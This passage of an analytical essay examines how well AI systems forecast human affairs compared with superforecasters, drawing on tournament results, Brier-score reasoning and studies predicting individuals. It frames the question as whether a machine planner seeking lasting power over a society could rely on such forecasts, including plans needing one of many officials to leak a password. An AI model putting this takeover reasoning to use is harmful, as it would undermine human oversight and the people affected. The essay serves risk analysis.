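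## How predictable human affairs have proved to be

Chaos, opponents and reflexive responses are reasons to expect people to be hard to predict, and forecasting tournaments give one measure of how hard. In these tournaments, people and machines give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and the organizers score the answers once the outcomes are known.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They reason that forecasts of such events have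 a lot of unavoidable error and that human forecasters are already close to the limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

If they are right, human forecasters are already near the informed benchmark, and a better model of the world would help a planner very little. But politics could depend heavily on chance and people could still misjudge the odds, so the amount of unavoidable error doesn't show how close forecasters are to that benchmark.

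Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate unavoidable error with two risks. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, further observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in the same way. That is plausible, but someone who knew what each government would do in a crisis might put the risk at 3% or 30%, and could plan with a much more accurate estimate.

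### What a forecasting score measures

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50%. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the score averages

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is due to chance and the second to the forecaster's ignorance. If the true probability is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the score averages 0.22. Knowing the true probability would improve it only to 0.21.

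Forecasting tournaments measure total error, but not how much of it comes from chance and how much from ignorance. If the best forecasters average 0.08, nearly all of that could be chance, or much of it could be ignorance that they share. A tournament can still rank forecasters who answer the same questions, because the chance term is the same for all of them.

### Machines against the best human forecasters

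The usual human standard for forecasting is the "superforecasters", a small group of exceptionally accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified through tournaments. At a June 2026 conference, Tetlock said it was strange to put so much effort into improving human judgment when AI might soon match or pass the best people (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In late 2025, the best model in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. If the superforecasters had known the exact odds, this gap would mean the model's forecasts were typically about 14 percentage points off. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

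AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

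The human predictions in this comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters last took part in ForecastBench. The institute uses a statistical method to compare those predictions with AI forecasts on later questions, and it accepts that the method becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the comparison is between machines that keep improving and human forecasts from a single point in time.

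ForecastBench also mixes two kinds of question. Some come from data series such as share prices, where a machine can look up how often similar changes have happened. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events, which require more judgment. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better). By July, Cassi's system ranked above them.

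The market questions are an imperfect test of foresight because ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, which they can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the price and none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. They may be equally good at judging one-off events, or they may both be staying close to a price that already reflects most public information.

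The forecasting website Metaculus ran a more direct contest in spring 2026. It put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI forecasting systems, or bots, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The questions ranged from elections to Tesla's quarterly car deliveries. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on separate questions.

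The score in this contest depends on how much probability each team assigned to what happened. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows, for each score, the probability the bots would have assigned to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question if the professionals had assigned it 50%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Bots' probability where the professionals said 50% |
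|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on December 1. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual professionals may still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot, though nine of them did in the spring.

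These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that machines wouldn't meaningfully outperform people. The bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year, but it's hard to tell from two tournaments whether they will now stop improving, especially as the change between the two was too small to distinguish from luck.

### Where the machines' skill comes from

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). People often rely on judgment when research would take too long, but a machine can do the research. For one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of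 the Pope's travels. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

This kind of skill reduces model uncertainty without requiring deep insight into human nature. It also suggests that some of what looked like chance to human forecasters was predictable from information they hadn't had time to read.

Betting markets give similar evidence. The founder of one forecasting company told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a person would need hours to find. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the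 rest.

### What the questions leave out

Tournament questions need clear answers soon enough to be scored. The Metaculus questions in spring 2026 all concerned events that would be settled by May. A plan to gain lasting power over a society would depend on what people do over years, and no machine has a long record of forecasting that far ahead.

Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. They estimated 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all three could draw on the same published research and might share its mistakes.

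Tournaments also provide little evidence of how well forecasters predict rare events. Alexander asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with monitoring of data centres to enforce it. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. A planner who would be ruined by such a treaty faces more than twice the risk if the second estimate is right. Yet if the true chance were 2.2%, answering 1% would worsen the Brier score by less than 0.0002 on average. Over 500 such questions, we would expect about 5 events if the lower figure were right and 11 if the higher one were, so even that many questions would only begin to show which was more accurate.

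Planners also need to know what would happen if they acted differently, which they can't learn from an ordinary forecast. A forecaster might correctly predict a recession after an election without knowing whether the election result would cause it. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

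The forecasters in these tournaments also stay out of the events they predict, and the people whose actions they forecast don't try to prove them wrong. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* predicts that political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts because governments react to one another's moves, and a machine trying to take control would provoke many such reactions.

AI progress has been hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but it then solved one. Alexander describes this as one of a series of underestimates. Forecasters who do well on elections can therefore still make the same mistake as each other when something new is changing the world quickly.

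### How much room is left at the top

In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. For American football, the model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. For films, it used the number of screens showing the film and how often people searched for it online. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films.

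Reeves has since used this result to argue that forecasters may be close to the limit of what can be predicted. If a market full of people who study the teams can barely beat a formula with two inputs, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

Alexander points out in a reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), that even important information looks minor on this measure. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4 points. So the market's extra information helped half as much as knowing how good the teams were.

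Alexander also argues that sport is a poor guide to politics because leagues try to keep matches uncertain, for example by capping salaries so that rich teams can't buy all the best players. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. When they looked only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the best market's typical error was 13.0, compared with 13.5 for the simple model, so its advantage was still small.

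On Metaculus questions, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets in the 2010 study beat it by 0.04. Alexander takes this as evidence that politics is more predictable than sport. It probably is, but the difference doesn't show how much better than the best forecasters anyone could do. Much of it could come from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

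Alexander then estimates how good the best possible AI forecaster might be. The estimates use a scale on which professional superforecasters score about 35, the world's best team between 40 and 50, and perfect foresight 100. Each estimate assumes that the step from the best people to the best possible AI will be about as large as some earlier advance. To show what the scores mean, Alexander imagines markets that skilled forecasters have left at 50% and asks what probability the AI would give, on average, to the events that later happen.

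| Earlier advance used as the guide | Best possible AI's score | Its average probability for events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best chess programs | 85 | 62% |

None of these estimates measures how much of the remaining error is due to chance. The first applies a gain from football and films, where the room for improvement may be unusually small. The second relies on figures that Samotsvety chose to publish about itself. The third may overstate the room for improvement, because chess involves no chance and a program can keep approaching perfect play, which a political forecaster may not be able to do. Alexander describes some of the conversions between scales as rough guesses and says the true figure could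 be very different. He gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

The 54% is an average, and an AI that knew the odds would give probabilities further from 50% on some questions. For example, if it correctly gave 64% on half the questions and 36% on the rest, the average probability it gave to the events that happened would be 54%.

Even so, this might not help the planner in the worked example, who should abandon the hedged plan only when one response is more than 80% likely. With forecasts of 64% and 36%, the planner would hedge every time. The highest estimate, 62%, could come from forecasts of about 75% and 25%, and the planner would still hedge.

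The same averages would help more if the AI's accuracy were concentrated in a few cases. Suppose it could predict the answer with certainty on 24% of the questions and could only guess at random on the rest. Its average would still be 62%, but it could use the right tuned plan on those 24% and gain 20 each time. That comes to 4.8 per decision, the most that any pattern of forecasts with this average could gain. On Alexander's most generous estimate, better forecasting would therefore recover less than a quarter of the 20 that hedging loses against the hindsight benchmark.

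This calculation favours the optimists, but it covers only questions where good human forecasters are stuck at 50%. A planner who is already 75% sure needs much less help to get past 80%. The forecasts would also be more valuable if hedging yielded less. If it yielded 60 instead of 80, forecasts of 75% and 25% would each let the planner gain about 15.

### Predicting particular people

Elections and company sales depend on many people, whose individual surprises partly cancel out. Predicting what will happen to one person is harder. In the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers used machine learning to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*.

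The data came from a study of about 4,200 American families, most of them with unmarried parents. Researchers had followed the children from birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time they were nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers gave them the outcomes for some families and scored their predictions for others.

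Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who ran the challenge, reported in 2020 that the best models explained only about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, this reduces the typical error by about 11% for grades and material hardship and by less than 3% for the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

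This is strong evidence that more elaborate methods couldn't have predicted the outcomes much better from these data, but weaker evidence that the children's lives were unpredictable. Six years passed between the last data and the outcomes, and a survey may not record an inspiring teacher or a parent's new illness. A planner who could read someone's messages from last week would have very different information.

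A different approach is to give a language model information about a person and have it answer questions as that person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. This comparison is useful because people's own inconsistency roughly limits how well anyone could predict their answers from an interview.

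A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people with their "digital twins", language models supplied with detailed information about each person. The twins' answers matched the people's about 75% of the time, but a model that knew only basic facts such as age and sex did just as well on that measure. The personal details did improve the correlation between people's answers and their twins', but only to about 0.2. At that level the twins account for about 4% of the variance, so they missed most of the differences between people.

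Models predict a person's choices better when they have a record of that person making similar ones. Also in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It usually predicted the next choice of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' specialized models did. But those people were making simple, repeated choices in a laboratory, and a general deciding whether to join a coup may never have faced a similar decision.

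Predictions about groups have been much more accurate. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was no lower for experiments whose results hadn't been published when the model was trained. The two correlations measure different things, since one compares individuals and the other average effects, but they show how a model can predict what usually sways people without being able to predict who will be swayed.

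Many plans can succeed without predicting what any particular person will do. If a planner needs one of 100 officials to reveal a password, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the planner has a 99% chance of success without knowing which official it will be. The unpredictability of individuals therefore gives little protection against plans that need only one of many people to act as hoped, and an intelligent planner would look for such plans.

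### Whether anyone can recognize the limit

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, thinks some of these limits will last. In a working paper that The Regulatory Review summarizes, he compares hopes for AI prediction with earlier hopes for central economic planning. He argues that AI will struggle to predict anything that depends on an enormous number of variables, such as a coin toss, and will struggle even more with complex systems whose parts influence one another. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1964 that it may be impossible to know enough about such a system to explain its past or predict its future.

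One of Sunstein's examples is whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on their childhoods, that morning's weather and countless other things. Nobody could collect all the data. Sunstein accepts that an AI that knew everything could predict it, and that a powerful AI might give accurate probabilities even for complex systems. He expects those probabilities to become more precise in some cases but not in others.

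Most of this argument concerns missing data rather than pure chance, so it supports the optimists only while those data remain unavailable. For example, a fast enough camera might make a coin toss predictable, as the Ishikawa laboratory's camera did for rock-paper-scissors. But thinking harder about the same data wouldn't help. A machine would need new sources of information, and people might notice and prevent it from getting them. The argument is also strongest against a planner who wants to run a whole economy, and weaker against someone trying to win one election, who needs to know much less.

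Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal, of Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, argue that nobody can know where the limit of predictability lies. They attribute the error that learning can reduce to missing data, poor use of the available data and poor models. The rest is irreducible error, which researchers can't measure directly. Yan and Rahal conclude that we can never know whether an imperfect prediction could be improved in an open and changing system, because new kinds of data may always appear.

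The case of the American seed numbers shows the problem with treating a forecaster's current error as irreducible. Pessimists have an equal problem, because the possibility of an undiscovered pattern is not evidence that one exists.

Forecasting successes are more informative than failures, though. If a forecaster achieves a Brier score of 0.08 over many questions, chance can't account for much more than 0.08 on questions like those, and each improvement lowers that maximum. Failure to improve doesn't establish a minimum, but it becomes stronger evidence of one as more people fail with different methods and data. This is why the Fragile Families result is stronger evidence than any single team's poor score.

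### What a plateau would mean

Alexander considers forecasting a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. If AI becomes as good at forecasting as the best people and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right that machines won't become superhumanly persuasive. If it keeps improving, we should expect it to keep improving at other skills too. Alexander thinks the answer should be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive by mid-2028.

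A plateau could have causes other than chance. People and machines that read the same news lack the same information, and systems that copy market prices will stay close to those prices however clever they are. Giving one system data that other systems don't have would help tell these causes apart. If its scores improved, a shortage of data would have caused the plateau.

If the plateau persisted even then, premise 2 would give the pessimists' argument little support on questions of this kind. A machine would estimate the odds no better than a good team of people and would have to hedge about as often. It would still have an advantage in replanning. The forecast about colds cost Alexander $8, took five minutes and drew on 212 sources, while a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A planner with forecasts that cheap and fast could check every part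 of its plan each day and change course sooner than its rivals.

If machines instead became much better forecasters than people, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about how close people are to the limit. Human planners would have been losing more to ignorance than they realized, and a machine could recover some of that loss. But as the estimates of 54% to 62% illustrate, a forecaster can be clearly better than any person and still be too unsure to give up a good hedge. The machine's advantage would also shrink if people used similar systems to plan their defences, just as the easy profits on Kalshi shrank when competitors arrived.

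Neither result would reveal much about plans that people are resisting. To assess those, forecasters would have to predict the effects of particular actions, and in the real world nobody can observe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. As Alexander explains, researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play it out many times, which gives them the true odds to compare with an AI's forecasts. They could then measure how much of the AI's error comes from chance and how much from ignorance, which no tournament about real events can do.
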